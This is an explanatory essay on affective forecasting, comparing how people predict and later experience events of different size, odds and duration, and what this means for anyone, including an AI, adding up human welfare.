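# Forecasts, experience and magnitude: whose sensitivity should an AI follow when it adds up human welfare?

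## What does it mean for a forecast and an experience to disagree about magnitude?

Affective forecasting is the prediction of how a future event will feel. Psychologists have compared many such predictions with what people report once the event arrives, and have found that people often expect magnitude (the size, duration or probability of an event, or the number of people it affects) to matter more to their feelings than it does. Forecasts and reports of experience can therefore put the same options in a different order, which is a practical problem for anyone who has to add up human welfare, such as a health ministry, a charity or an AI system that ranks policies.

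In a hypothetical lottery with prizes of 100 and 1,000 dollars, a woman who holds a ticket expects winning 1,000 dollars to feel far better than winning 100. Just after the draw, someone asks the winners how happy they are, and those who won 1,000 dollars give nearly the same answer as those who won 100. In *Distinction Bias*, Hsee and Zhang (2004) describe a similar case, in which people compare winning 2,000 dollars in a casino with winning 4,000. On their theory, these people are likely to overpredict how much happier the larger win would make them.

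The ticket holder was wrong about the minutes after the draw. But 1,000 dollars may pay a month's rent and 100 dollars will not, and if she was thinking about the rent, the winners' answers don't show whether she was right.

### Whose utility?

One person can fill four roles at different times. The forecaster predicts, before the draw, how a win will feel. The experiencer reports how it feels while it happens or just after. The rememberer looks back later and rates the whole episode. The chooser buys the ticket, or gives up a Saturday's wages for a chance at the larger prize. *Back to Bentham?* (Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin, 1997) distinguishes the kinds of utility that match these roles and adds one that matches none of them.

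| Source | Kind of utility | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Forecaster | Predicted utility | A belief about how good or bad a future experience will feel |
| Experiencer | Instant utility | How good or bad a single moment feels |
| Rememberer | Remembered utility | An overall rating of an experience after it has ended |
| Chooser | Decision utility | The weight an outcome has in a person's choices |
| A calculation | Total utility | Instant utility added up over the whole length of an experience |

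Researchers measure instant utility through reports made on the spot or bodily signs such as facial expressions. Nobody feels total utility, so researchers compute it from a record of moments. Read (2024), in *Back to Kahneman*, draws that record as a line over time, with instant utility as the height of the line at any point and total utility as the area beneath it. He also adds an anticipating self, who enjoys a party for days beforehand. This enjoyment is itself an experience, so the ticket holder's excitement the day before the draw is instant utility, while her belief about how winning will feel is predicted utility.

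Economists mostly work with decision utility, which they infer from what people choose. To show what this can miss, Kahneman and colleagues open with the story of a man with profound amnesia who has two toasters. One works normally, but the other gives him an electric shock when he takes out the toast, and he gasps and pulls back his hand. By the next morning he has forgotten the shock, so he expects none and does not care which toaster he uses. The toasters have equal decision utility for him, though his experiences with them are quite different. If he picks at random, he will get about 180 shocks a year, a total that only an observer keeping count would know.

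An economist could reply that the man merely lacks information. If he were told about the shock, he would use the right-hand toaster, so the story shows only that experience can differ from uninformed choice. That is a fair reply, but Kahneman and colleagues think the man may be less unusual than he looks, because people with normal memories also chose to repeat avoidable pain in their experiments. They argue that economists tend to be too confident that people generally know what is good for them. They do not conclude that someone should take over the man's choices, and they think a sounder case against interference would rest on the value of freedom and the risk that officials abuse their power.

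### Sensitivity as a slope

Magnitude sensitivity is how much a rating changes when the magnitude changes and all else stays the same. *General Evaluability Theory*, a paper on when people react to differences in such things as income or temperature, has the term "value sensitivity" for much the same idea. It is a slope:

sensitivity = (rating₂ − rating₁) / (magnitude₂ − magnitude₁)

Suppose people rate the happiness of winning from 0 (no happier than before) to 10, with these invented results.

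| | 100 dollars | 1,000 dollars | Points per extra 100 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasters | 3.0 | 9.0 | 0.67 |
| Experiencers | 7.0 | 7.6 | 0.07 |
| Experiencers who care little for money | 1.0 | 1.6 | 0.07 |

The forecasters' slope is ten times as steep as the experiencers', but the experiencers still have strong feelings. At 7.0 and 7.6, they are delighted with either prize. People who care little for money have exactly the same slope as the experiencers and hardly any feeling at all. The slope measures only how much difference extra dollars make within this range, so one has to look at the level to see how strong the feeling is.

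The forecasters are also wrong in both directions. They expect 3.0 from the small prize, which brings 7.0, and 9.0 from the large one, which brings 7.6. On average they expect too little joy, even though they greatly overestimate how much the amount of money matters. Summarizing this as "people exaggerate how events will affect them" would leave out the underestimate.

A slope also depends on the stretch of the scale over which it is measured. Between no prize and 100 dollars, the experiencers' ratings rise seven points and the forecasters' only three, so the experiencers are more sensitive there. Hsee and Zhang expect the ratings of people who face a single outcome to look roughly like this, steep around zero or some other reference point and flat elsewhere. Students who each imagined one sales figure for their own book of poems gave ratings of 2.18 out of 9 for no buyers, then 7.14, 7.57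 and 7.86 for 80, 160 and 240 buyers.

The slope can also vary in sign. Buechel, Morewedge and Zhang (2016), in *Impact bias or underestimation?*, note that winning more money presumably feels better than winning less, while winning 100 dollars presumably feels better after a 1 percent chance than after a 99 percent chance. A forecaster who is very sensitive to probability therefore expects joy to fall steeply as the odds improve. If forecasters exaggerate both effects, they should overestimate the joy of a large, unlikely prize and underestimate the joy of a small, likely one. An experiment in the journal article also titled *Impact bias or underestimation?* found this pattern for a larger prize that forecasters did not expect to win and a smaller prize that they did.

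*Affective Forecasting Accuracy in Everyday Life* found that people could tell which days or unpleasant events would leave them feeling better or worse than usual, and that any absolute errors were small. But the study covered ordinary days and annoyances, and it did not vary the size of an event while holding the rest fixed, which is necessary to measure a slope.

### Size, duration, probability and numbers

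Jeremy Bentham's *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789) lists intensity, duration, certainty and propinquity (nearness in time) as the factors that make a pleasure or pain greater or less for one person. It lists intensity and duration separately, and there are good reasons to do so.

The size of an event can change how intense a moment feels, and the person having the experience is well placed to report whether it does. If people who win 1,000 dollars feel no better than people who win 100, there is no extra pleasure in that moment to count.

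Duration works differently. Two people have toothaches of the same constant strength, say 4 on a scale of pain. One toothache lasts ten minutes and the other twenty. At minute five both sufferers give the same rating, and they are both right. Yet by simple addition the pain comes to 40 in one case and 80 in the other. A sufferer whose ratings do not rise with the clock has given no evidence that length is unimportant. He has only reported that the pain stayed the same. (A rating made afterwards may ignore length because of how memory works, which psychologists call duration neglect, and that is a separate matter.)

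Buechel, Zhang and colleagues (2014), in *More Intense Experiences, Less Intense Forecasts*, note that a prospect is worth more the likelier it is, and that people believe winning brings more joy the less likely it was. Suppose that belief is false and winners are equally happy whatever their odds were. A 90 percent chance still gives the prize to about nine ticket holders in ten, and a 10 percent chance to about one in ten, so the higher chance produces about nine times as many happy winners.

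No one's experience reflects the number of people affected. If a thousand patients are in pain, each of them feels only their own pain.

A lottery winner rates her own gain, while someone who reads about the thousand patients in a newspaper rates how he feels about what has happened to others. In reviewing earlier work on magnitude, Buechel and colleagues (2014) group studies of money won with a study of reactions to death tolls, as cases in which forecasters and experiencers differ in sensitivity. That grouping makes sense for a theory of attention and emotion, but it is hazardous for adding up welfare because the two kinds of rating are easy to confuse. The winner's rating, which changes little with the size of the prize, is direct evidence about the welfare in question, since the welfare is hers. If the newspaper reader is about as sad over a thousand deaths as over ten, his rating is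 evidence about his own mood, which may deserve a small entry of its own, but it is almost no evidence about the loss to those who died.

### What an aggregator needs

An aggregator is any person, agency or AI that combines many people's welfare into one ranking of options. In the simplest version, it gives each option the value

W = Σᵢ Σₛ pₛ ∫ uᵢₛ(t) dt

where uᵢₛ(t) is how good or bad person i feels at time t if outcome s comes about, and pₛ is the probability of that outcome. The integral adds up the moments of each person's experience. The sum over s weights each outcome by its chance, and the sum over i runs through the people.

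Only u is an intensity. Suppose we must choose between giving one person ten minutes of pain at strength 6 for certain and giving each of forty people an even chance of ten minutes at strength 3. The single person's pain is worse by intensity alone, but the formula gives 60 units of pain for that person and 600 for the forty, even though none of the forty feels pain above strength 3.

The source of u can change the ranking by itself. In the lottery, the organisers might choose between one prize of 1,000 dollars and two prizes of 100, with every winner's happiness lasting equally long. The single large prize wins by 9.0 to 6.0 on the forecasters' numbers, but the two small prizes win by 14.0 to 7.6 on the experiencers' numbers. If the forecasters had overestimated the happiness from every prize by 20 percent, the ranking would not have changed. Happier Lives Institute's *Affective forecasting*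 (2025) makes this point about global problems, arguing that a consistent error would not change priorities but that the errors are larger for some problems than for others. It suggests that people are likely to underestimate chronic conditions, especially mental illness.

The formula requires ratings with a true zero, because if a neutral hour scored 5, every extra hour of feeling nothing would count as a gain. Kahneman and colleagues think people can identify such a point, much as they can tell when water feels neither hot nor cold. A 7 from one person must also mean the same as a 7 from another, and the record must be complete. Read argues that the total for an episode can stand for its value only if the measure captures everything the person feels at each moment and the episode would leave the rest of the person's life unchanged. He could not think of a real event that would leave the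 rest of a life unchanged. A prize that pays the rent certainly would not, and an aggregator that recorded only the minutes after the draw would leave out most of what the ticket holder may have cared about.

Kahneman and colleagues offer their method only for cases where a "separate value judgment" has already made experienced utility relevant. They do not hold that pleasure and pain are all that matters, so someone has to decide that u should represent feelings before adding anything up.

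An aggregator must therefore choose whose sensitivity to follow separately for each part of the formula. Forecasts, reports made on the spot, memories and choices can all give different estimates of a moment's intensity. We can also time an experience with a clock, estimate the probability of an outcome, and count the people affected. An aggregator that takes u from the winners' ratings accepts their account of how winning felt. If it also treats twenty minutes of pain like ten, or a thousand patients like one, because somebody's rating hardly changed, it is using that rating to set a quantity that the person was in no position to feel.

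## Do people expect size to matter more than it does when the event comes?

People often expect size to matter more than it does, at least in the laboratory. Most of the experiments on a person's own gains and losses use small things such as a dollar, a cookie or a piece of chocolate. People predicting how these will feel tend to expect a bigger difference in feeling between the larger and smaller outcomes than people report just after receiving one or the other. Psychologists have two main explanations, one about what forecasters compare and one about what experiencers notice. Both are useful to an aggregator because they imply different forecasts should be distrusted.

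### Comparing options side by side

People usually compare several options when they choose, but afterwards they live with only one. Hsee and Zhang call the first situation joint evaluation and the second separate (or single) evaluation. A buyer who visits a house of 3,000 square feet and another of 4,000 can easily see that the second is bigger. After she moves in, she has no second house to compare hers with, and either would probably seem roomy. While comparing, she may overpredict how much the difference will matter to her later, a mistake Hsee and Zhang call distinction bias.

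They expect this mistake only for differences of degree. If one option is good and the other bad, or if the two fall on opposite sides of a reference point the person has in mind, the difference will still be clear to someone who faces only one of them. A job-seeker may therefore overestimate how much happier she would be earning $70,000 a year than $60,000, but correctly judge how much worse a tedious job would be than an interesting one.

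Their first study, the one about the book of poems, had 249 students. Some saw a single sales figure. Another group saw all four figures together and predicted how happy they would be with each, on the same 9-point scale.

| Buyers | Students who compared all four figures | Students who saw one figure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.66 | 2.18 |
| 80 | 3.34 | 7.14 |
| 160 | 6.26 | 7.57 |
| 240 | 8.54 | 7.86 |

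Going from 80 buyers to 240 adds 5.20 points for the students who compared the sales figures and only 0.72 for those who did not. Going from no buyers to 80 adds 1.68 points for the students who compared and 4.96 for those who did not. Eighty copies seem few next to 240, but students who were told only that 80 people had bought their book expected to be delighted.

Nobody in that study sold a book, so the table compares two kinds of imagining. Hsee and Zhang's second study, with 360 students, used a real task, which was reading a list of 10 or 25 words that were either pleasant, like "love", or unpleasant, like "hatred". Students who compared all the lists predicted 6.03 for 10 pleasant words and 6.73 for 25, while those who read one list reported 6.69 and 6.27. For unpleasant words, the predictions were 4.00 and 3.33, and the reports were 4.62 and 4.64. The students were very accurate about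 the difference between pleasant and unpleasant words. They expected 10 pleasant words to score 2.03 points higher than 10 unpleasant ones, and the actual gap was 2.07.

Hsee and Zhang also asked some students to predict after hearing about only one of the lists. These predictions were much like the readers' reports. On this evidence, the error came from knowing about the other lists, not from forecasting itself.

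The third study, with 243 students in China, added a choice between writing about a personal failure while eating a 15-gram chocolate and writing about a personal success while eating a 5-gram one. Those who chose on behalf of others predicted happiness ratings of 2.67 for the large chocolate and 0.47 for the small one, on a scale from −4 to 4. Students who were given one of the two packages without choosing rated the large chocolate at 1.65 and the small one at 1.94. About 65 percent of choosers picked the failure and the large chocolate, yet the students who received that package felt much worse overall than those who received the other (−0.71 against 2.41).

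This result is striking, but the design has a weakness because the large chocolate always came with the memory of a failure. Hsee and Zhang asked the students to rate the chocolate by itself, but a bad mood may have made it slightly less enjoyable, in which case the flat ratings partly reflect the effect of that memory. The students who chose for themselves predicted a gap of 1.29 points between the chocolates and reported one of 0.64. In a group of about fifty, the reported gap is not statistically distinguishable from zero or from the predicted gap. Hsee and Zhang suggest that these students remembered the other chocolate and so still compared the two slightly.

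People can also bring their own standard of comparison. When Hsee and Zhang replaced the sales figures with a professor's grade for the book, from A to D, students who saw one grade gave almost the same ratings as students who saw all four. Students already know how good a B is. Hsee and Zhang consider such cases the exception, though it is easy to think of other possible examples. Someone on a tight budget may know just as exactly what another fifty dollars would do.

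*Misprediction of affective outcomes due to different evaluation modes* (Anvari, Olsen and colleagues, 2021) repeated the first two studies with 824 people recruited online. The poetry result, which is about imaginary sales, held up. The result for words did not hold up in a version where people copied and pasted the words, because those who compared the lists did not consistently overpredict the effect of a longer one. This failure is awkward for distinction bias because people really performed the word task, and an aggregator needs that sort of evidence to learn about experience.

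### Small sums of money

Comparison does not seem to be the whole explanation, because people also forecast poorly when they think about one sum by itself. *The (Relative and Absolute) Subjective Value of Money* (Buechel and Morewedge, 2014) describes an experiment, published by Morewedge and others in 2007, in which people received either 5 or 25 dollars for reporting their happiness five times a week. Those who got 25 dollars were no happier than those who got 5. According to Buechel and colleagues, the forecasters in that research considered a single amount and still underestimated how large a gain has to be before it changes how they feel.

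The 2007 work was about splitting gains. *Hedonomics*, a chapter on small influences on happiness, explains that dividing a fixed amount into several chunks and enjoying them on separate occasions can bring more happiness than having it all at once. If receiving 5 dollars feels as good as receiving 25 dollars, then five separate payments of 5 dollars could bring five times as much happiness as one payment of 25. An aggregator that counted only happiness at the moment of receipt would split every large benefit into the smallest pieces people still noticed.

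In other experiments in the Buechel and Morewedge chapter, people who had won 20 dollars in an even gamble were as happy on hearing the result as people who had won 1 dollar. Pedestrians who got 20 dollars to spend were as happy afterwards as those who got 5, so the amount makes little difference even after the first few seconds. But people did care whether they had won the larger or smaller of two possible amounts. When a scratch-off ticket showed two amounts, winners of 3, 5 and 7 dollars were equally happy as long as they had won the larger one.

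Buechel and Morewedge think this happens because money has no value of its own and almost no upper limit. Someone who finds a 5-dollar bill in a car park has to compare it with something, and usually uses whatever standard is nearest. If they are right, how happy people say they are with a sum of money depends partly on the standard they happened to use, and an aggregator who does not know that standard will struggle to interpret the rating.

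### The attention account

The second explanation is that people feel more strongly during an event than when they imagine it. Someone imagining skydiving may predict terror, and may even overestimate it, while feeling fairly calm. In the air, she feels the fear itself. Strong feelings hold attention on whatever causes them, and because attention is limited, less remains for facts about the outcome, such as how large it is or how likely it was. Facts that a person isn't thinking about can hardly affect how she feels. A forecaster has attention to spare for these facts, so she gives them more weight than they have once the event arrives.

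Morewedge, Gilbert and colleagues (2010), in *Consuming experience*, tested an early form of this idea with potato chips. In one experiment, 45 Harvard students either ate chips or imagined eating them, after eating or imagining chocolate or sardines. Those who only imagined eating rated their enjoyment of the chips at 115.4 after sardines and 74.6 after chocolate, on a line 143 millimetres long. Those who ate gave practically the same rating after sardines (94.4) as after chocolate (96.9).

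The other food on the table affected students' enjoyment of the chips when they ate slowly. Students who ate one chip every 15 seconds, roughly their natural pace, enjoyed the chips about equally whether chocolate or sardines lay on the table. At one chip every 45 seconds, enjoyment was 107.6 beside the sardines and 75.3 beside the chocolate, close to what forecasters had predicted for both speeds. With more time between bites, the students apparently had enough attention left to think about what they were missing.

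Morewedge and colleagues also found a case in which experiencers were more sensitive than forecasters. When the other food was a better or worse brand of chips, which made comparison easy, eaters rated the target chips 23.9 millimetres higher after the worse brand than after the better one, while forecasters expected a difference of only 3.2 millimetres. The researchers also warn that eating may absorb people more than a salary or a home does, so the error could be smaller for salaries and homes.

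### Tests with odds

Buechel and colleagues tested the attention account directly in six experiments. All six varied the odds of winning and kept the prize the same size, so they tell us about size only if attention affects responses to odds and to size in the same way. The experiments largely remove the comparison that Hsee and Zhang blame, because nearly every forecaster and winner learned about only one set of odds.

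In Experiment 1, 61 pedestrians each drew a ball from a bag of ten. The experimenters told half of them that one ball was marked with an X worth 1 dollar, and the other half that nine were. All ten were marked, so everyone won. Before drawing, forecasters rated how happy they would be if they won. Experiencers rated their happiness after winning. Forecasters expected an unlikely win to feel better than a likely one, but experiencers' ratings were slightly higher after a likely win. A second experiment extended the pattern to losing.

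The table gives average happiness in three of the experiments. The scale runs from 1 to 13 for the dollar prize and from −100 to 100 for the cookies.

| Prize and condition | Forecast, 10% odds | Forecast, 90% odds | Winners, 10% odds | Winners, 90% odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 dollar (Experiment 1) | 9.53 | 7.27 | 10.00 | 10.63 |
| Cookie, two digits to remember (Experiment 3) | 64.22 | 46.62 | 50.60 | 60.94 |
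| Cookie, eight digits to remember (Experiment 3) | 60.20 | 60.17 | 71.72 | 61.55 |
| Wrapped cookie (Experiment 5) | 56.81 | 33.66 | 41.38 | 41.69 |
| Unwrapped cookie (Experiment 5) | 38.85 | 44.36 | 46.11 | 44.11 |

In Experiment 3, 185 students kept either two or eight digits in mind, which varied how much attention they had left, while they rated a cookie they might win or had just won. Forecasters remembering two digits expected the odds to matter, but those remembering eight had the same expectations at both odds, and so resembled winners in their insensitivity to the odds. The longer number had little effect on the winners' sensitivity, which fits the idea that they were already giving the cookie most of their attention. Winners also rated the outcome as more emotional than forecasters did, as the first step of the account requires.

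In Experiment 4, 75 people won a dollar in a computer game, and half had to recall their chance of winning before rating their happiness. Without the reminder, winners rated their happiness at 11.31 when the odds were 10 percent and 11.44 when they were 90 percent. With the reminder, the ratings were 12.84 and 10.50. This 2.34-point gap is slightly larger than the one forecasters expected on the same scale in Experiment 1. It seems people can enjoy beating long odds about as much as forecasters imagine, provided they are thinking about the odds. A similar reminder had no detectable effect on forecasters, who presumably already had the odds in mind.

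Buechel and colleagues argue that this rules out two rival explanations, that winners cannot use the odds and that they consider them irrelevant. It is harder to dismiss a third, that asking people for their odds just before asking how happy they are may suggest to them that the two answers should be related.

The last two experiments changed how strongly the forecasters felt. In Experiment 5, 343 people saw the cookie they might win either in its opaque wrapper or lying on top of it. A separate group had found the unwrapped cookie far more tempting and vivid, though they did not think it worth more money. Forecasters who saw the wrapped cookie again expected the odds to matter more than they did. Those who saw it unwrapped correctly expected the odds to make little difference.

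The forecasters who saw the bare cookie may have known more about the prize, so in Experiment 6 everyone first won a dollar. Some people then rated their happiness, and others predicted how they would feel about winning the same game a week later. Those who predicted straight away predicted happiness of 9.45 when the odds of winning were 10 percent and 10.43 when they were 90 percent. Those who first watched a calm three-minute video about the universe predicted 10.74 and 9.48. Both groups had just had the experience they were predicting, but only the video group, whose excitement had faded, expected an unlikely win to feel better than a likely one.

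### What each account predicts

The two explanations can both be true, and Buechel and colleagues use both. An earlier study by Mellers and others found that odds did affect people's happiness with winnings. Buechel and colleagues explained the difference by noting that participants in that study had played many gambles with different odds and could compare them. Still, the two explanations lead to different answers in several situations.

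| Situation | If comparison causes the error | If attention causes the error |
|---|---|---|
| A forecaster considers one outcome alone | The forecast is about as flat as experience | The forecast is still steeper than experience |
| A winner recalls the size or odds of her own prize | Little changes, unless she knows what counts as large | Her happiness depends more on the size or odds |
| A winner sees what else she might have won | Her happiness depends more on what she won | The same, if she has attention to spare |
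| A forecaster has to remember a long number | Little changes | The forecast becomes flatter |

The evidence on the first row conflicts. Students who predicted their feelings about a single list of words were about right, while pedestrians who predicted their feelings about a single set of odds were wrong. Attention can make people more sensitive to a number only if the number means something to them, which may explain the difference. Anyone can tell that a 10 percent chance is low, because chances run from 0 to 100, but few people know whether 25 is a lot of pleasant words.

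For the same reason, reminding a woman that she has won 1,000 dollars may do very little for her happiness if she has no standard for prizes, while telling her that most winners got 100 may do a great deal. Buechel and colleagues reminded people of odds, so their result does not settle what a reminder of size would do. Showing people the alternative had mixed results. The scratch-off winners responded strongly to the second amount on the ticket, but the students eating chips at a normal pace ignored the chocolate in front of them, which attention explains better than comparison does.

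Winners who recalled their odds and winners who did not were both reporting a real experience, but their reports had different slopes, which makes it hard for an aggregator to know which to use. A worker is reminded of her salary by every payslip and again when the rent is due, whereas the winner of a free cookie may never think about the odds again. A single rating, which depends on what the person was attending to at the time, is therefore a poor guide to how much a lasting difference in income will matter over a year.

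### How much weight the experiments can bear

The stakes were tiny, and most people rated their happiness within moments of winning. The quick ratings suit a theory about attention, because Buechel and colleagues wanted to measure happiness before people had time to adapt or explain the event away. However, the ratings could not reflect anything people later bought with the prize.

Some of the samples were also small. Experiment 1 had about fifteen people in each group, and their ratings varied so much that the difference in happiness between winners at long odds and winners at short odds has a margin of error of roughly two points either way. Winners at long odds could actually be more than a point happier, while forecasters expected a difference of 2.26 points. But winners who received no reminder showed no clear effect of the odds in any of the six experiments, and that consistency is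 stronger evidence than any single result.

The evidence for the explanation is weaker than the evidence for the gap. In four of the six experiments, the key result has a p value (the probability of a difference at least that large if there were really none) of .03 or .04, just under the usual limit of .05. The result of Experiment 6 is the most fragile. Its main analysis covers 133 people and excludes the 38 percent of participants who failed a check on whether they had read the instructions. With everyone included, the p value rises from .03 to .19 and the result is no longer statistically significant. Buechel and colleagues had decided on the exclusion before they analysed the data, and it is reasonable to think that people who skip the instructions never learned their odds. But this experiment is the one that separates strength of feeling from knowledge of the prize, so the case for that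 part of the theory depends on the exclusion. In Experiment 4, 48 percent failed the same check, but the pattern held when they were included, with a p value of .05.

Buechel's summary of a talk on this research, *Why Affective Forecasters Overestimate the Influence of Outcome Specifications*, mentions a seventh experiment with "initial evidence" that the findings extend to magnitude. The published paper contains six experiments and says only that the theory is likely to generalize.

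### Too high and too low

The journal article *Impact bias or underestimation?* took the theory further by varying two features of an event at once. If forecasters are too sensitive to a feature, their predictions and their experience form two lines of different steepness, and the lines cross somewhere. For straight lines the error is

forecast − experience = (b_F − b_E)(m − m*)

where b_F and b_E are the forecasters' and experiencers' slopes, m is the magnitude, and m* is the magnitude at which the lines cross. With the invented ratings for the lottery, the lines cross at about 767 dollars. Forecasters expect too little from any prize below that and too much from any prize above it.

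When an event has several such features, the errors add together under the theory. For example, the errors about size and odds should partly cancel for a large, likely prize. The experiment with a larger, unexpected prize and a smaller, expected one fits the theory, but the prizes differed in both size and odds, so we can't tell from it how much of the error came from size.

A second experiment used unpleasant videos. People overestimated how bad it would be to watch a long video about an event close in time, and underestimated how bad it would be to watch a short one about a distant event. Two more experiments traced the difference in sensitivity to how emotionally rich the event was for forecasters and experiencers, which again supports the attention account. The underestimates matter because a lot of earlier research had found that people generally expect events to affect them more than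 they do. The 2016 summary of *Impact bias or underestimation?* lists several exceptions to this tendency, including the hurt caused by milder forms of sexism and the sadness of fictional stories.

An aggregator therefore cannot correct forecasts by reducing them all by the same percentage. In the lottery example, this would improve the prediction for 1,000 dollars but worsen the one for 100 dollars. The aggregator would have to estimate both slopes, or at least find where the lines cross, separately for each kind of event.

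Forecasts of losses may need their own correction. People commonly expect a loss to hurt more than an equal gain would please them. In two studies reported in *Loss Aversion Is an Affective Forecasting Error*, gamblers predicted this too, but their losses affected them less than they had expected. They had underestimated how readily they would explain the loss away and overestimated how long they would dwell on it. An aggregator that relied on such forecasts would be too reluctant to approve a policy that gives some people a small loss and others an equal gain. However, the studies involved gambling, and a lost bet is presumably easier to explain away than a lost home.

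### Larger sums, and whether experience is flat

Buechel and Morewedge's review takes its evidence on larger sums mainly from surveys, which compare people at different incomes and have no matching forecasts. In some of this evidence, more money seems to make little difference to well-being. Average well-being in Japan did not rise between 1958 and 1987, although income per person grew fivefold. A well-known 1978 study found lottery winners not much happier than similar people who had not won. But the review also cites later work by Gardner and Oswald, who found better mental health among people with medium-sized wins.

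Comparison with other people could explain part of this. People in richer neighbourhoods report less happiness than people with similar incomes in poorer ones, especially if they spend time with their neighbours. If everyone's income grows together, as in Japan, nobody moves ahead of the neighbours. A raise for one household may also make its neighbours a little less happy, and an aggregator that counted only the effect on the household with the raise would overstate the total gain.

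Within a population, though, richer people do tend to be happier, and Buechel and Morewedge report that a logarithmic curve fits the relationship best:

happiness = a + b × ln(income)

On this curve, every doubling of income adds the same amount, about 0.69 × b, so going from 10,000 to 20,000 dollars a year adds as much as going from 100,000 to 200,000. An extra 10,000 dollars adds about seven times as much to an income of 10,000 as to one of 100,000. The curve keeps rising, but more slowly as income grows. Their review also repeats a 2010 estimate by Kahneman and Deaton that most of the benefit stops at about 75,000 dollars a year. In a later reanalysis, Kahneman, Killingsworth and Mellers found that, for most people, happiness kept rising well above that income.

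The curve also helps to explain why experiments with small prizes find so little. For someone who lives on 20,000 dollars a year, another 20 dollars is an increase of 0.1 percent. If happiness followed total income in this way, the effect would be about 0.001 × b, too small for any experiment of the usual size to detect. We would therefore expect these experiments to find no difference between 5 and 25 dollars even if money mattered a great deal, and they provide almost no evidence about the difference between 5,000 and 25,000.

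Happiness is probably less sensitive to the size of an event than people expect, but there is little reason to think that size makes no difference. Happiness hardly changed with the size of a modest gain when people received only one and rated it straight away. It changed a good deal between nothing and something, and also when winners thought about their odds or had an easy comparison to hand. The surveys suggest that happiness also changes with income, but these correlations cannot prove that money causes the happiness, since healthy and cheerful people may earn more to begin with. They also cannot show whether people overestimate the effect of a large sum as they do the effect of a small one, because researchers would need to ask for people's predictions before the money arrives.

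## Is the flatness in the feeling or in the rating scale?

Researchers know a winner's happiness only through the number she chooses to describe it, and two people can choose the same number for quite different feelings.

Suppose Ana wins 100 dollars and Beth wins 1,000. If we could measure happiness perfectly, we would find that Ana's is 8 units and Beth's is 12. We then ask them to rate their happiness from 0 to 10. Ana takes 10 to mean the happiest she can imagine being about a prize, which for her is 10 units. Beth takes it to mean the same, but her larger win has raised the most happiness she can imagine to 15 units. Each is eight tenths of the way up her own scale, so both answer 8, even though Beth is 50% happier.

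Prati and Senik (2026), in *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?*, use a formula that covers this case:

rating = (feeling − shift) / stretch

The shift is the level of feeling that a person rates 0, and the stretch is the amount of feeling that each point covers. Ana's rating is (8 − 0) / 1 = 8, and Beth's is (12 − 0) / 1.5 = 8. The slope of the ratings between the two prizes is therefore zero, although Beth is 4 units happier.

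People seem to fit scales to the range they have in mind. Prati and Senik describe an experiment in which people matched ages to labels running from "young" to "old". The participants divided the longest life they thought likely into equal intervals of about 15 years, so what they meant by "old" depended on how long people live.

A scale also has a ceiling. If Beth used Ana's scale, she would have to report her 12 units as 10. Ceilings probably had little effect in the experiments with dollar prizes, because reminding winners of the long odds could still raise their ratings.

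Refitting the scale is a more serious worry for the study about the book of poems. Students who compared all four sales figures had to place them on one scale, while students who saw only one figure could set the top of the scale to suit that figure. This difference alone could produce Hsee and Zhang's results, even if nobody mispredicted how happy they would be. Refitting explains the experiments with odds less well, because forecasters and winners each knew only one set of odds.

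### Predicting one thing and reporting another

The wording of the question can cause a different mismatch. In a typical study, people imagine an event and predict how they will feel "in general" some days later. After the event, researchers ask them how they feel in general, without mentioning the event. Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012), in *Accuracy and Artifact*, suspected that forecasters, having just imagined the event, predict how they will feel about it, while people asked after the event report their overall mood.

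They tested this on 394 students before and after the 2008 US presidential election. Half predicted how happy they would feel in general if Barack Obama won, and half predicted how happy they would feel about his victory. The wording barely affected the forecasts. Obama's supporters predicted 7.43 and 7.50 out of 9, and John McCain's supporters 3.01 and 3.06. After the election, however, students who rated their general happiness gave more moderate answers than they had predicted, whichever candidate they supported. Among students who rated their happiness about the result, McCain's supporters felt as bad as they had expected, and Obama's felt slightly better than they had expected. The correlation between forecasts and later ratings was .30 for the general question and .89 for the specific one.

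Another group of students answered the general forecasting question and then explained how they had understood it. Between 75 and 81 percent had taken it to be about the election, depending on how the researchers worded the alternatives.

The third study is the most useful here because its event varied in size. Students predicted how they would feel in general after an exam grade that was lower than, the same as or higher than they expected. Some of them first answered two extra questions, about how happy they would feel about the grade and whether it would affect their overall mood, which made it clear that the general question was about something else. The table gives average happiness, on a scale from 1 to 9, for the students who went on to receive each grade.

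| Question | Lower than expected | As expected | Higher than expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| In general, usual procedure: forecast | 4.42 | 7.81 | 8.27 |
| In general, usual procedure: report | 6.36 | 6.45 | 6.55 |
| In general, after extra questions: forecast | 5.40 | 6.00 | 6.78 |
| In general, after extra questions: report | 6.03 | 6.40 | 5.44 |
| About the grade: forecast | 4.34 | 6.42 | 7.33 |
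| About the grade: report | 4.04 | 6.33 | 7.78 |

Most students got a lower grade than they expected. Their forecasts were wrong by 1.94 points under the usual procedure and by 0.63 after the extra questions, about two thirds less.

The slopes also changed. Under the usual procedure, forecasts rose 3.85 points from the lowest column to the highest, while reports rose only 0.19. When the question was about the grade, forecasts rose 2.99 points and reports 3.74, so experiencers were at least as sensitive as forecasters. Only about ten students in each condition got a better grade than they expected, so these slopes are rough. But the contrast is large, and the students who were much happier about a good grade were no happier in general.

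Both kinds of answer can be true. A student may be delighted whenever she thinks of her grade but think of it for only ten minutes a day. Her total utility for the week also depends on the hours when she isn't thinking about it. An aggregator that applied her feelings about the grade to the whole week would greatly overstate her happiness. Levine and colleagues have shown that people predict their feelings better than the usual procedure suggests, but those forecasts still can't be used as a week's total.

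Levine and colleagues also combined 84 earlier studies, which had 9,870 participants in total. They measured overestimation in standard deviations, where 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. When researchers asked after a delay, overestimation was 0.80 for general feelings and 0.37 for feelings about the event. When they asked straight after the event, it was 0.16 for general feelings and −0.01 for feelings about the event.

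These are errors in the overall level of forecasts, and a result of zero can hide an error in how much forecasts change with size. The analysis includes two results from Hsee and Zhang, 0.00 and −0.36. Neither shows an overestimate of level, although their forecasters expected size to matter too much. Misreading the question probably also explains little of the gap for word lists, cookies and dollar prizes, since people in those experiments rated their happiness almost immediately.

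### Wilson and Gilbert's reply

The tendency to expect events to affect one's feelings more than they do is called "impact bias", and Timothy Wilson and Daniel Gilbert had done much of the work that established it. In their reply, *The impact bias is alive and well* (2013), they accused Levine and colleagues of leaving out contrary studies, classifying studies badly, merging conditions that were meant to have opposite effects, and miscoding some results. They calculated that people asked about an event straight afterwards had overestimated their feelings by 0.50, or by 0.35 without the most disputed studies.

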